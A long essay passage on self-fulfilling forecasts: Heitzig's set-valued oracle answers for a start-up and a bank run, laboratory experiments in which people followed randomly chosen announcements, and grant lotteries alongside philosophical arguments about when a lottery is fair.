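In the example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the start-up raises. If the oracle announced 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that number would become the actual chance of success, though 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle refuses to answer, the chance is 0.4.

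Let C be the set of probabilities that the oracle announces and f(C) the actual chance of success after the announcement. The natural first requirement, that f(C) be one of the probabilities in C, is too weak. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 can both meet it, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives the founder no information. The requirement also doesn't prevent the founder from narrowing the answer down. If the oracle announces "somewhere from 0.1 to 0.9", she may settle on 0.3 and act on that, and the answer gives her no reason not to.

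Heitzig's stronger requirement covers every such reading. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ stands for any part of the answer C that the founder might adopt as her own view, including all of C and the empty set, which represents no answer. The equation requires that whichever part she acts on, the resulting chance of success lies in C. It also requires that every probability in C would result from her acting on some such part.

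A smallest set of this kind always exists. We can call a set watertight if every reading of it leads to a probability inside it. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 is watertight, so there is at least one. Consider the set of probabilities that belong to every watertight set. Any reading of this set is also a reading of each watertight set, so the result lies in all of them, and this set is watertight too. Each probability in it results from some reading, because removing one that didn't would leave a smaller watertight set. So it is strongly self-consistent, and no strongly self-consistent set can be smaller, because every one of them is watertight. It always contains the result of giving no answer, so it is never empty.

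This applies a theorem by Knaster and Tarski. Unlike the theorem of 1954, it doesn't require the response to be continuous, so it covers the epidemic in which no single number was correct because officials acted only above a threshold. But in that case the smallest set contains only 0% and 100%, which is correct but doesn't help officials decide.

### The founder's answer

The oracle can build the smallest set from the bottom up, starting with 0.4, the chance of success if it gives no answer. If the founder acted on 0.4, the chance would be 0.31, so the oracle adds 0.31. If she acted on 0.31 alone, the chance would be 0.23, and if she acted on 0.4 and 0.31 together, it would be 0.27, so the oracle adds both of these and continues in the same way. Because 0.4 is below the unstable forecast of 0.8, the new values move down towards 0.1 and never reach the two higher forecasts. The final answer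 contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

That answer would be awkward to publish, so Heitzig suggests allowing only unbroken ranges, which would make it 0.10 to 0.40. In simple cases, the range runs from the no-announcement baseline to the stable forecast that someone would reach by starting from that baseline and revising.

The smallest answer leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although either would come true if the oracle announced it alone. Heitzig therefore offers a second rule, which reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the start-up, this even-handed answer is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

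If the oracle announces that whole range, the chance of success depends on how the founder reacts to ranges. Heitzig assumes that she responds to the midpoint, but that a wide range unsettles her and pulls the result towards 0.4. Announcing only the midpoint, 0.5, would give a chance of 0.417. For a range this wide, 0.417 gets a weight of 0.52 and 0.4 gets a weight of 0.48, so the chance of success is 0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4, or about 0.41.

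That is almost exactly what would have happened without an answer. The even-handed set is nearly neutral in effect here only because of the numbers in the example. The model assumes that uncertainty pulls the founder back to the baseline, and the midpoint happens to give almost the same result. For the bank, the even-handed range is 10% to 90%, and if depositors act on the midpoint, the chance of a run rises from 20% to about 48%.

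### What the designers still choose

The counterfactual oracle, the Scaffold with a fixed criterion and Heitzig's sets all leave the predictor no choice among correct answers. The table compares them by applying each rule to the bank, where the baseline is 20%, assuming that depositors treat a range as a forecast of its midpoint.

| Rule | What the newspaper publishes | Actual chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
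| Forecast what happens if nobody reads the answer | 20% | about 16% |
| Self-consistent forecast with the least harm | 10% | 10% |
| Self-consistent forecast closest to 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Smallest strongly self-consistent range | 10% to 20% | about 12% |
| Even-handed range | 10% to 90% | about 48% |

These rules leave the AI nothing to choose, but none of them keeps the chance of a run at 20%. By picking the rule, the designers can change that chance by up to 50 percentage points, much as the editor chose the forecast by choosing where to start revising.

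Heitzig separates three things that "unbiased" could mean for the set-valued oracle. The rule leaves the oracle nothing to select, and it treats success and failure alike, so swapping the two labels wouldn't change the answer. But the smallest set may leave out some self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig calls the choice between the smallest and the even-handed answer "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which is better. Someone also has to decide whether the oracle may report scattered points or only unbroken ranges. Heitzig offers the construction as a criterion for LawZero's Scaffold, but the Scaffold publishes a single output and would need some changes to use a set-valued oracle.

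The smallest answer also depends heavily on the baseline. If the start-up had a 0.85 chance of success without a forecast, the smallest range would be 0.85 to 0.90, and the founder would never hear the pessimistic forecast. Heitzig defends this because someone who starts from the baseline and keeps revising wouldn't reach the other forecasts anyway. That is reasonable if everyone agrees on the baseline, but as with the pollster who stops publishing, "no answer" can mean that a trusted oracle gives no forecast today or that nobody ever built it. If investors take a missing forecast as bad news, the two baselines could lie on opposite sides of the unstable forecast, and the designers' choice of baseline would determine whether the range is pessimistic or optimistic.

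Somebody must also estimate the response function, and the data for this are poor, because the developers see only what followed the answers the oracle published. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately estimating what would have followed other answers remains an open problem, and Heitzig also lists it as an unanswered question. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data. This could teach an AI the general idea, but perhaps not how a particular bank's depositors will behave. When the baseline lies close to an unstable forecast, a small error in the estimate can put the baseline on the wrong side of that forecast.

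Even so, it matters that designers can fix a rule before anyone asks a question. The newspaper's editors know which bank they are writing about, but the designers of a general-purpose oracle choose one rule for millions of questions, most of which nobody has thought of yet, so they can't know whom it will help in each case. This supports their claim to neutrality of aim, provided the rule doesn't refer to particular outcomes, as the harm criterion does. A lottery among the self-consistent forecasts would also take the choice away from the predictor, but unlike a fixed rule, it wouldn't give the same side the advantage every time the same situation came up. Under the rule that publishes the forecast closest to 50%, for example, every bank with this response function would face a 60% chance of a run, and an investor who knew the rule could bet against all of them in advance.

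## Laboratory markets that followed random announcements

A lottery among self-consistent forecasts can fail if people know about it. Suppose a newspaper tells depositors that the chance of a bank run is 90%, and that it picked this figure by tossing a coin. Depositors may reasonably ignore the figure, and if enough of them do, the forecast will be false, even though it would have been true had they believed it.

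In the 1970s and 1980s, economists explained why people might follow an announcement they know is random. Experimenters have since tested the idea on well over 1,500 people, and the results depend heavily on how many of them have to follow the announcement at once.

### Why anyone would follow a coin

Two players each choose A or B without talking to each other. If both choose A, the first player gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 3. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Both players want to match, but the first prefers A and the second prefers B.

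Now somebody tosses a coin in front of both players and announces "you will both choose A" if it lands heads and "you will both choose B" if it lands tails. After heads, if each expects the other to choose A, the first player gets 3 by choosing A, the second gets 1, and either would get nothing by choosing B. The second player therefore does best by choosing A, even though she would have preferred tails. Neither player can gain by ignoring the coin while the other follows it, although both know the announcement is random. Over many tosses, each gets 2 on average.

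Without the coin, the only equilibrium that doesn't favour one player is for each to choose at random separately. The first player chooses A three quarters of the time, and the second chooses A one quarter of the time. The first then expects 0.75 from either choice (3 × 1/4 from A or 1 × 3/4 from B), and so does the second, with the letters swapped. They match in only three games out of eight on average, and both expect less than the 1 that the loser of the coin toss gets.

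Both announcements are self-consistent forecasts, and the coin picks one of them. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a general version of this arrangement, now called a correlated equilibrium. A random device sends each player a public or private signal, and each player has a rule for acting on it. The rules form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by breaking their rule while the others follow theirs.

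In 1983 the economists David Cass and Karl Shell described a similar idea. They used "sunspot" to mean a random event that has no effect on people's tastes, resources or technology, and that affects an economy only because people expect one another to react to it. The name recalls William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who thought that real sunspots caused business cycles by affecting harvests. If a market could settle at either a high or a low price, a sunspot that everyone sees can determine which.

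In *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018), Geiger, Besserve and colleagues proved a related result about forecasts of crowding on roads and in cafeterias. If users trust the forecasts and act on them, and the forecasts always come true, the users' choices form an equilibrium, meaning that none of them could expect to do better by choosing differently. But the proof assumes that users trust the forecasts, and they might not if the forecasts were chosen by coin toss.

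### A market that obeyed a coin toss

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, reported the first direct evidence that people will follow such a signal. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, with two units each to trade. It also had two equilibria, as Duffy explains in *Macroeconomics*, a later survey of laboratory work. If the price was 150 or more, a high set of values and costs determined everyone's profits, and if it was lower, a low set did. Traders therefore had good reason to trade at whichever price they expected, high or low. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one, as in the game with two players.

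Before each of ten trading periods, the experimenters tossed a coin in public and announced either "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". Everyone knew that the coin chose the announcement. Some sessions used a call market, where traders all submit bids and offers at the same moment and a single price clears the market. In those sessions, the price followed the coin every time. Other sessions used a double auction, where traders see one another's bids and offers as they arrive. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2012) reports that the announcements mattered in only four of nine double-auction cases.

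Duffy thinks the double auction gave traders a chance to push the price towards the equilibrium they preferred. If so, people who dislike a randomly chosen announcement can undo its effect when they can watch one another and act before the outcome is settled. This is a problem for choosing among election forecasts by lot, because the side that loses the draw has the rest of the campaign to prove the forecast wrong.

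The wording may have mattered too. When the coin chose between "the forecast is sunshine" and "the forecast is rain", traders in the call market ignored the announcement. But these sessions also left out the training rounds in which other traders had learned to connect the forecast with the price, so the missing training may explain the result as much as the wording does.

Fehr and colleagues managed without any training. They had 288 students in Berlin play in groups of six, pairing them at random in each of 80 rounds. Both members of a pair picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and each earned

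200 − d²/50

points, where d was the distance between their numbers. Every match paid the full 200 points, whichever number they matched on. With no signal to guide them, all six groups settled on 50. That is the safest number, because a partner can be at most 50 away, which still leaves 150 points.

In six other groups, both partners saw the same random signal on their screens, either 0 or 100. A quiz beforehand made sure they knew that it didn't affect their pay. By the end, at least four of the six members of every group were following the signal. This was risky because someone who picks 0 while their partner picks 100 earns nothing. On average, their choices were 47 away from 50, compared with less than 1 in the groups without signals.

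This is good evidence that people will follow a random announcement purely to coordinate, because nobody in these groups had reason to think it contained information about payoffs. But a small change weakened the effect. When each player also received a private random hint, only five of twelve groups came to follow the public signal fully. Some players acted on their private hints even though these were also uninformative, and real depositors and voters have plenty of private hints.

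### Random forecasts of a bank run

*Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) reports the experiment closest to the newspaper's problem. It had 18 sessions of ten people each. In every round, each person had one unit of money in a bank and decided whether to withdraw it or wait. Those who withdrew each received a fixed amount r, or an equal share of the bank's money if it couldn't pay them all in full. Those who waited shared the remaining money and the return it earned.

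In the most interesting version, r was 1.54 and the remaining money doubled. If e of the ten people withdrew, each person who waited received

2 × (10 − 1.54e) / (10 − e)

or nothing if the bank had run out. Everyone got 2 if nobody withdrew, and everyone got 1 if they all did. With three withdrawals, waiting and withdrawing paid almost exactly the same, so waiting was the better choice only if at least seven of the ten waited. Both a general run and a general wait were therefore equilibria, like the crowded and the empty village dance.

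Before each round, the screen showed one of two forecasts, either that three or more people would withdraw or that three or fewer would. The instructions explained that a random process generated the forecasts, and that the experimenters could predict the number of withdrawals no better than the participants could.

In four of the six sessions of this version, people followed the forecasts for all 50 rounds. On average, between 0.4 and 2.1 of the ten participants withdrew after a calm forecast, and between 7.8 and 8.5 after an alarming one. In the other two sessions, they followed the forecasts for about the first 20 rounds. But too few of them went back to waiting after the early calm forecasts, and both groups ended in a permanent run.

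Arifovic and Jiang also varied how many people had to wait before waiting paid more than withdrawing. When two in ten were enough, almost everyone waited whatever the forecast was, and when nine in ten were needed, almost everyone withdrew. In theory, a random forecast could decide the outcome in all three versions, but it did so only where people were unsure what the others would do. Fehr and colleagues describe a similar 2009 result by Beugnot and others, in which three players ignored a random announcement of "strike" because "work" paid more and was no riskier. So a self-consistent forecast, one that would come true if everyone believed it, can still fail because nobody believes it.

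### Ten people and eighty people

A real bank has far more than ten depositors, so Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and recruited 1,246 people to play the same game, some in groups of ten and others in groups of 78 to 90. They also told participants that the forecasts could be wrong and that the experimenter knew no better than the participants did. They counted a group as settled if at least 80% of its members were playing the same way over the last ten rounds.

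| Payment for withdrawing early | Chance that the next forecast repeats the last | Six groups of ten | Four large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 50% | 3 ran, 2 followed the forecasts, 1 waited | all ran |
| 1.54 | 80% | 4 waited, 2 ran | all ran |
| 1.33 | 80% | all waited | all waited |

No large group ended up following the forecasts. One with 84 members followed them for most of the session, but when the forecast changed to calm in round 39, too few people went back to waiting, and the group stayed in a run from then on.

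The small groups in the middle row also come closest to replicating Arifovic and Jiang's study, with the same number of players, the same payments and the same chance of a repeated forecast. Four of six groups followed the forecasts to the end in the earlier study, but none of six did in this one. With so few groups, luck may explain part of the difference, but even in a group of ten the effect looks fragile. *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) reports similarly mixed results from a simulated economy where some equilibria paid better than others. Some groups followed random announcements, and others settled on a single equilibrium.

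Under the standard theories that Arifovic and colleagues checked, group size shouldn't matter. The researchers offer two possible explanations for why it did, without choosing between them. People may find a large crowd harder to predict and so play safe. Also, one person who switches to waiting can visibly shift the total in a group of ten but not in a group of eighty. The starting point probably made things worse, since in the first paid round of the middle-row sessions 31% of people in the large groups withdrew despite a calm forecast, about the share at which waiting stops paying.

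This is discouraging for the newspaper, because a lottery needs at least two forecasts that would come true. In the large groups with the riskier payments, only a forecast of many withdrawals, not one of few, would have come true. A central bank might do better than the experimenters, since it could truthfully say that it had checked its forecast and expected it to be right, and it would have more authority than a message on a laboratory screen.

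### When disclosing the draw changes the answer

None of these experiments seems to have compared a random announcement that people knew was random with one they believed was a real forecast. So they show that a disclosed draw can work, but not how much disclosure reduces its influence.

The effect of telling readers that the forecast was chosen by coin toss should depend on why they were following it. Suppose one depositor withdraws on reading "90%" because she expects the other readers to withdraw, and another because he assumes the newspaper has found something wrong with the bank's loans. Learning about the coin toss removes his reason to withdraw, but she keeps hers as long as she still expects the others to go. If she suspects that many readers were like him, though, she will expect a smaller run and may leave her money in too. So disclosure can weaken the forecast's effect even on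 people who never thought it contained any information.

Players seem to ignore a signal because they doubt that other players will follow it. Fehr and colleagues describe an experiment by Cason and Sharma (2007) in which about 80% of players followed recommendations that would pay off if their partners followed them too. More players followed them when their partner was a machine known to obey. Cason and Sharma concluded that those who refused mostly lacked confidence in their partners.

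If some people were treating the forecast as information, disclosing the draw changes the response function, and the forecaster has to check again which figures would come true. Take the newspaper's bank, where 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent and the chance of a run is 20% with no announcement. Suppose that disclosing the draw removes a tenth of the forecast's influence, so that every announcement moves the chance of a run only nine tenths as far from 20% as it did before. Announcing 90% then produces a chance of 83%. Announcing 83% produces about 78%, and every lower forecast down to about 12% also produces a chance below the announced figure. About 12% is now the only self-consistent forecast, so the newspaper no longer has several to choose among by lot.

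This small change does so much damage because the bank's response line runs very close to the diagonal between 60% and 90%, so a slight weakening moves it away from the diagonal. The laboratory bank can tolerate more people ignoring the forecast, because everyone there chooses between two actions. If two of the ten people ignore a calm forecast and withdraw, the other eight still get 1.73 by waiting, more than the 1.54 they would get by withdrawing. If a third person withdraws, the two choices pay about the same. An alarming forecast can tolerate many more people ignoring it, since withdrawing is still at least as good as waiting when six of the ten wait.

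Timing also matters because depositors, unlike the participants in these experiments, can act between learning about the random process and seeing its result. If the newspaper says on Monday that it will toss a coin on Tuesday to choose between forecasts of 10% and 90%, the chance of a run is already 50% on Monday, and a cautious depositor will withdraw before the toss. To avoid this, the newspaper would have to explain its method and announce the result together, and even then it could surprise readers only once. This is less of a problem for election forecasters, because most people can't vote until polling day.

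### Is a drawn forecast honest?

Oesterheld and colleagues treat a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent. By that standard, a 90% forecast drawn by lot is honest if the chance of a run is 90% once people have read the whole announcement, including the part about the coin.

A forecast chosen by lot can mislead readers even if it comes true, because they normally assume that the forecaster has learned something about its subject. A depositor who sees "90%" with no explanation will think the newspaper has new information about the bank, when it only tossed a coin to choose the figure. To avoid this, the newspaper would have to say that more than one figure would have come true, that it drew lots between them with stated chances, and that it expects this figure to be right because of how readers will respond to it. This would be unusually candid, since most forecasters who influence events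 don't mention the other forecasts they could have made.

The experimenters met part of this standard. They were truthful about their method, but they used the word "forecast" for statements they had no particular reason to believe. A newspaper that had checked its figures before the draw could meet more of the standard, because it would believe what it printed. Arifovic and Jiang also ran six practice rounds, in which they fixed the number of withdrawals beforehand so that every forecast came true. That is a reasonable way to teach people what an announcement means, but a newspaper that invented a run of successes before its first real draw would be deceiving its readers.

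Some people will say, in the spirit of King and Mertens, that an announcement isn't a forecast if everyone understands how it works. On that view, "you will both choose A" is a proposal, like suggesting a place to meet, and can't be true or false. This seems right for the two players, and the person with the coin could say "let's make it A" without losing anything. The view fits the bank less well, since nobody would propose a run. "Forecast" still seems a fair word for a statement the speaker expects to come true, provided the speaker also explains why.

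Other outlets may report only that the newspaper puts the chance of a run at 90%, and many depositors will then never learn that it chose the figure by tossing a coin. A forecaster who wants to be accurate has to allow for this, because which figure comes true depends on how many readers know the method. But if 90% comes true only because most readers don't know the method, the forecast depends on a misunderstanding that the newspaper could have foreseen, and explaining the method in the original article doesn't fully excuse that. An honest forecaster should therefore draw only among figures that would still come true if every reader knew about the draw.

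## Research grants drawn by lot: when a lottery is fair

The laboratory markets show when people will follow a randomly chosen announcement, but not whether a random choice is fair to those who lose by it. Research funding offers better evidence on fairness. Several large funders have for years used lotteries to choose among scientists who badly wanted grants, and have asked some of them what they thought of the method.

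### Screening, then drawing

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay up to NZ$150,000 for health research that might overturn existing ideas. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Applicants write six pages without giving their names. Three reviewers each vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable, and an application with at least two yes votes enters the pool. A spreadsheet then gives each application in the pool a random number, and the council funds them in ascending order until the money runs out.

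| Year | Applications | Passed by reviewers | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 |

Over these seven years the reviewers rejected 308 applications, and only 30 lost in the draw. In 2016 and 2018 the council could afford to fund every application that passed review, so none were rejected by lot.

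The scheme is still running, and seven projects shared just over NZ$1 million in the 2026 round, according to the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026). Under the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), reviewers also vote on whether the research is likely to advance Māori health, and they no longer meet to discuss disputed applications.

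The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses lots more sparingly. Panel members rate each proposal from 1 to 9, and a statistical model turns the ratings into a ranking, adjusting for members who mark harshly or missed a vote. A committee then sets a funding line based on the available money. If the line runs through a group of equally good proposals, the committee may draw lots within that group or fund none of it, as the SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* explains. Staff put numbered slips into opaque capsules and draw them from a clear bowl, on film. The foundation first drew lots for ordinary project grants in March 2021, and the draw affected 9 of 278 proposals, according to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. Drawing lots at that point in the ranking makes sense because reviewers agree least about proposals near the funding line, as Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) point out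 in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*.

From 2017, the private Volkswagen Foundation in Germany shortlisted 80 to 120 applications in each round of a programme for risky ideas, and a jury that didn't know the applicants' names chose the best 15 to 20. Staff then put every application the jury thought fundable into a drum, including those it had already chosen, and drew as many as the jury had picked while the foundation's legal adviser watched. The foundation could then compare the applications chosen by the jury with those drawn by lot.

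The British Academy has used a draw since 2022 to award its Small Research Grants, worth about £10,000 each, in the humanities and social sciences. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the draw decides among the roughly 60% that pass. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) announced that the trial would continue until 2028. The neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache is also trying to introduce a draw, in a small Canadian sleep research programme. In The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), he describes sitting on a panel that was discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time.

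All these funders review first and draw lots afterwards. Another German foundation, which funds innovation in university teaching, reversed the order. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) report in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that in 2024 the foundation received 6,033 short expressions of interest, of which 5,792 were eligible. It drew 500 by lot, invited those applicants to write full proposals, and funded 152 after review.

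### What the draws changed

At the British Academy, applications rose by about 70% after the draw began. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% of applicants to 19%, and from 11% of award holders to 17%. Their share of awards stayed two points below their share of applications, so most of the change came from who applied, though the academy takes it as a sign that the process is fairer. A draw can't favour anyone, so the remaining gap must come from the screening or from luck. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) gives interim figures in which the gap nearly closes, with non-white researchers rising from 25% of applicants to 35% and from 19% of winners to 34%. Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, said he hadn't expected the announcement of a lottery to attract people who had previously ruled themselves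 out.

Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60% of the Volkswagen Foundation's projects led to publications, whether the jury or the lottery had picked them. This is encouraging for anyone worried that a lottery picks worse projects, but it is not very precise. The whole programme made only 183 grants, some of them before the lottery began, so the comparison could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. The lottery also included only proposals that the jury thought fundable, so the result doesn't show how well a lottery among all applicants would work.

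Drawing lots before review saves the most work, because most applicants never write a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimate that this approach cost applicants, reviewers and staff about €4.2 million of working time in 2024, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing had written a full proposal. Women's share of awards rose from 38% in 2022 to 47% in 2024, but the foundation awarded the 2022 grants first come, first served, so these figures don't compare the lottery with ordinary peer review.

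Applicants' opinions of a draw depend on when it happens and how they fared. In New Zealand, 63% of those who answered a survey found the draw acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. Support was 78% among winners and 44% among people the reviewers had turned down. Winners were also much more likely to answer. If those who didn't answer held the same views as those in their group who did, support among all applicants from 2013 to 2018 would have been about 50%. The 2019 applicants answered before they knew their results, and 74% of them approved, which is probably the best single measure of what people think of the rule itself.

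Only five people who had lost a draw replied to the survey, so it is weak evidence about the group whose view matters most here. Three of the five still thought the draw acceptable, though none wanted it for other kinds of grant. The Volkswagen Foundation received no complaints from applicants, according to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), but the foundation surveyed only people who had won.

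Applicants to the German teaching fund were almost evenly split between preferring a draw before review (49.6%) and preferring conventional review (47.8%). Most liked the reduced workload, but only 35% preferred the draw on grounds of fairness. A theory of fair lotteries should be able to explain why a draw before review seems less fair than a draw after it.

### Stone's rule and its conditions

The political theorist Peter Stone has given the clearest account of when a lottery is just. Under Stone's just lottery rule, whoever hands out a good must use a fair lottery if four conditions hold:

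- There isn't enough of the good for everyone with a claim to it.
- Nobody can divide it.
- The claims are equally strong.
- No other reason favours one claimant over another.

Grants usually meet the first condition. The British Academy has said that it would fund every application that passed its threshold if it had the money.

Research grants meet the second condition less clearly. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defends a council in Brighton and Hove that caused an outcry by allocating school places by lot, and points out that two children can hardly share a place by attending on alternate days. But a funder can divide a research budget, giving twice as many people half as much. Half the money for an experiment may buy nothing useful, though half a travel budget still pays for a shorter trip. To some extent, funders make their grants indivisible by fixing the size.

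The Swiss draw comes closest to meeting the third condition, because it is confined to proposals that the panel can't separate. The pools in New Zealand and Britain must contain some proposals that reviewers would rank above others if asked. Ten people in the New Zealand survey suggested that, if draws spread to other grants, funders should fund the outstanding applications first and draw lots among the rest. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers often disagree about the same application, and that their scores poorly predict how much research a funded project produces. So the proposals may differ in quality without anyone being able to tell which are better, and that gives the person choosing almost as good a reason to draw lots as a true tie would.

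The fourth condition matters when a funder cares about something besides quality, such as supporting young researchers. If that is a good reason to favor some applicants, the funder should act on it before drawing lots, or hold a weighted lottery that gives young researchers better odds, because an equal lottery alone would give them no advantage.

A draw before review doesn't meet the third condition, because it eliminates applicants before anyone has compared their claims. The argument for it is that it saves everyone time, which would explain why applicants liked the reduced workload but doubted that the draw was fair.

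A draw picks a winner without using reasons, so it keeps bad ones, such as a reviewer's dislike of a rival, out of the decision. Stone calls this the sanitizing effect and uses it to justify lotteries. A draw also excludes good reasons, and a review of Stone's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concludes that a lottery is appropriate when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. Screening improves this balance because reviewers can use good reasons to remove weak proposals before the draw.

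Stone judges allocations by whether they treat like cases alike, put stronger claims first and avoid waste. The Swiss option of funding nobody in a tied group treats them all alike but may leave a good project undone. The reviewer of Stone's book doubts that waste has anything to do with justice. On this view, throwing away a kidney that two patients need would be wrong but would at least treat them equally, while a fair draw would leave some injustice because the loser suffers bad luck. Saunders similarly suspects that lotteries make people uneasy because people really want the same outcome for everyone.

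### What a chance is worth

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that nobody can therefore tell whether one person has been treated fairly without knowing how the others fared. When two people have equal claims to one grant, some unfairness is inevitable, but a draw gives each an equal chance, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. In his explanation of why lotteries are fair, unlike Stone's, the chance itself is something of value that the funder hands out.

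In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning argues that a chance isn't a benefit of that kind. Suppose several hungry people want the only can of food, and the organiser will hand out can openers before deciding who gets the can. Everyone should want an opener, but that doesn't mean they should prefer this procedure to one that gives the can and an opener to the same person, because an opener would be no consolation to those who didn't get the can.

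In Henning's main example, you and a stranger are drowning, and the rescuer can reach only one of you. The rescuer will either toss a fair coin or save whoever's name is already written on a slip of paper, and you have no idea whose name that is. Your prospects are 50% either way. If the coin toss gave you something extra, it would be worth paying a little money for it, and you might even accept slightly worse odds of survival to get it. Henning thinks that makes no sense if all you care about is being saved. The prospect of rescue already includes the value of a chance, so Broome's view counts it twice.

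Stone rejects surrogate satisfaction for another reason, building on work by David Wasserman. If chances could make up for not getting the kidney, the patient who doesn't get it should get a larger share of the chances. But nobody can arrange that, because giving one patient a better chance makes that patient more likely to get the kidney.

These objections seem right about what a chance does for the person who holds it. They don't show that the two procedures are equally fair, because someone wrote the name on that slip, possibly for a bad reason. Saunders, who accepts Broome's idea, holds that a lottery only needs to be unpredictable to the people involved, so a coin that has already landed under someone's hand still gives a fair draw, as does a biased coin if nobody knows which way it is biased. The slip could also be a fair lottery on that view, provided the rescuer didn't choose the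 name.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists have argued over the same point in more formal terms. In the 1950s John Harsanyi proposed judging a policy as if you had an equal chance of being anyone affected by it, which means choosing the policy with the highest average expected benefit. Suppose Anna and Ben have equally good proposals and the funder has one grant. Let v be the value to society if Anna gets it. Their claims are equal, so the value is also v if Ben gets it. A coin toss then has the value

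½v + ½v = v

which is exactly the value of simply giving the grant to Anna. Any theory that ranks lotteries by the expected value of their outcomes gives this result.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a "fair shake" and handing the grant to Anna doesn't. He accepted expected value as a sensible guide for one person's choices, but not for a society's choice between people.

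In his 1975 reply, Harsanyi doubted that tossing coins made a society fairer. He added that an extra draw would be superfluous anyway, because we can think of everyone as having already had an equal chance of being born as anyone else. Saunders thinks this reasoning would also permit racial discrimination. A school with one place and two equally good applicants, one white and one black, could always admit the white child, and nobody could complain, because each had an equal chance of being either. But nobody really had that chance. The two children already exist, and the black child knows that the school will reject her.

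Mark Machina later described a puzzle for Diamond's side. A mother has one sweet and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin says his mother should toss again, because she preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the sweet. The mother can answer that he has had his chance. She can support this with Henning's point that a coin toss gives someone a 50% chance only if people treat the result as binding.

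Broome and others have tried to reconcile the two sides by describing the outcomes more fully. "Ben loses after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ben loses without being considered", and if society values the first more, the coin toss has the higher expected value. This preserves the expected-value calculation, but it means accepting Diamond's point that the final distribution of grants isn't all that matters. Harsanyi's theory can also favour a draw if people dislike unfair treatment enough for it to reduce their welfare. But that would give a funder no reason to be fair to someone who would never find out they had been treated unfairly.

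### Is a draw the only impartial method?

A lottery meant to exclude bad reasons may not need equal chances. In *What Makes a Lottery Fair?* (1980), George Sher asked what equal chances could mean when physics may already have settled how a coin will land. His answer depends more on control than on probability. Roughly, a draw is fair if nobody who prefers one claimant can use that preference to determine who wins.

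Henning goes further and denies that fairness requires lotteries at all. A rescuer who doesn't know two people's birthdays could pick a random date and save whoever has the next one. If A's birthday falls a week before B's, A has about a 98% chance, yet racism or favouritism cannot have affected the choice. If that is acceptable, Henning sees no reason why the rescuer shouldn't save whoever blinks first, or just pick someone, as we pick a stranger to ask for the time.

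Drawing lots between two equal claims doesn't prevent bias in the earlier judgement that they are equal. This weakens a defence of lotteries that Henning anticipates, that we can't trust ourselves to pick without bias. A sexist reviewer will rate a woman's proposal below an equally good one by a man, so hers will never reach the draw. This is a serious problem for grant lotteries, since New Zealand's reviewers rejected about ten proposals for every one the draw rejected. Hiding applicants' names from reviewers, as New Zealand and the Volkswagen Foundation did, deals with this bias more directly than a draw can.

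Still, Henning's argument doesn't show that funders should choose without a lottery. A lone rescuer has no time to draw lots and no record of favouritism, whereas a panel knows many of the applicants' institutions and will face the same people again next year. Henning accepts that lotteries can be useful and denies only that we may condemn people for not using one.

In 2022, another critic argued that impartiality, as Stone understands it, is neither sufficient nor necessary for a just lottery, because a person's intentions may not match the probabilities. An impartial official might toss a coin that she believes is fair but that nearly always lands heads, leaving the person who called tails with almost no chance. Conversely, a corrupt official might toss a fair coin that he believes is loaded in his friend's favour. Both claimants then have an equal chance, even though he isn't impartial.

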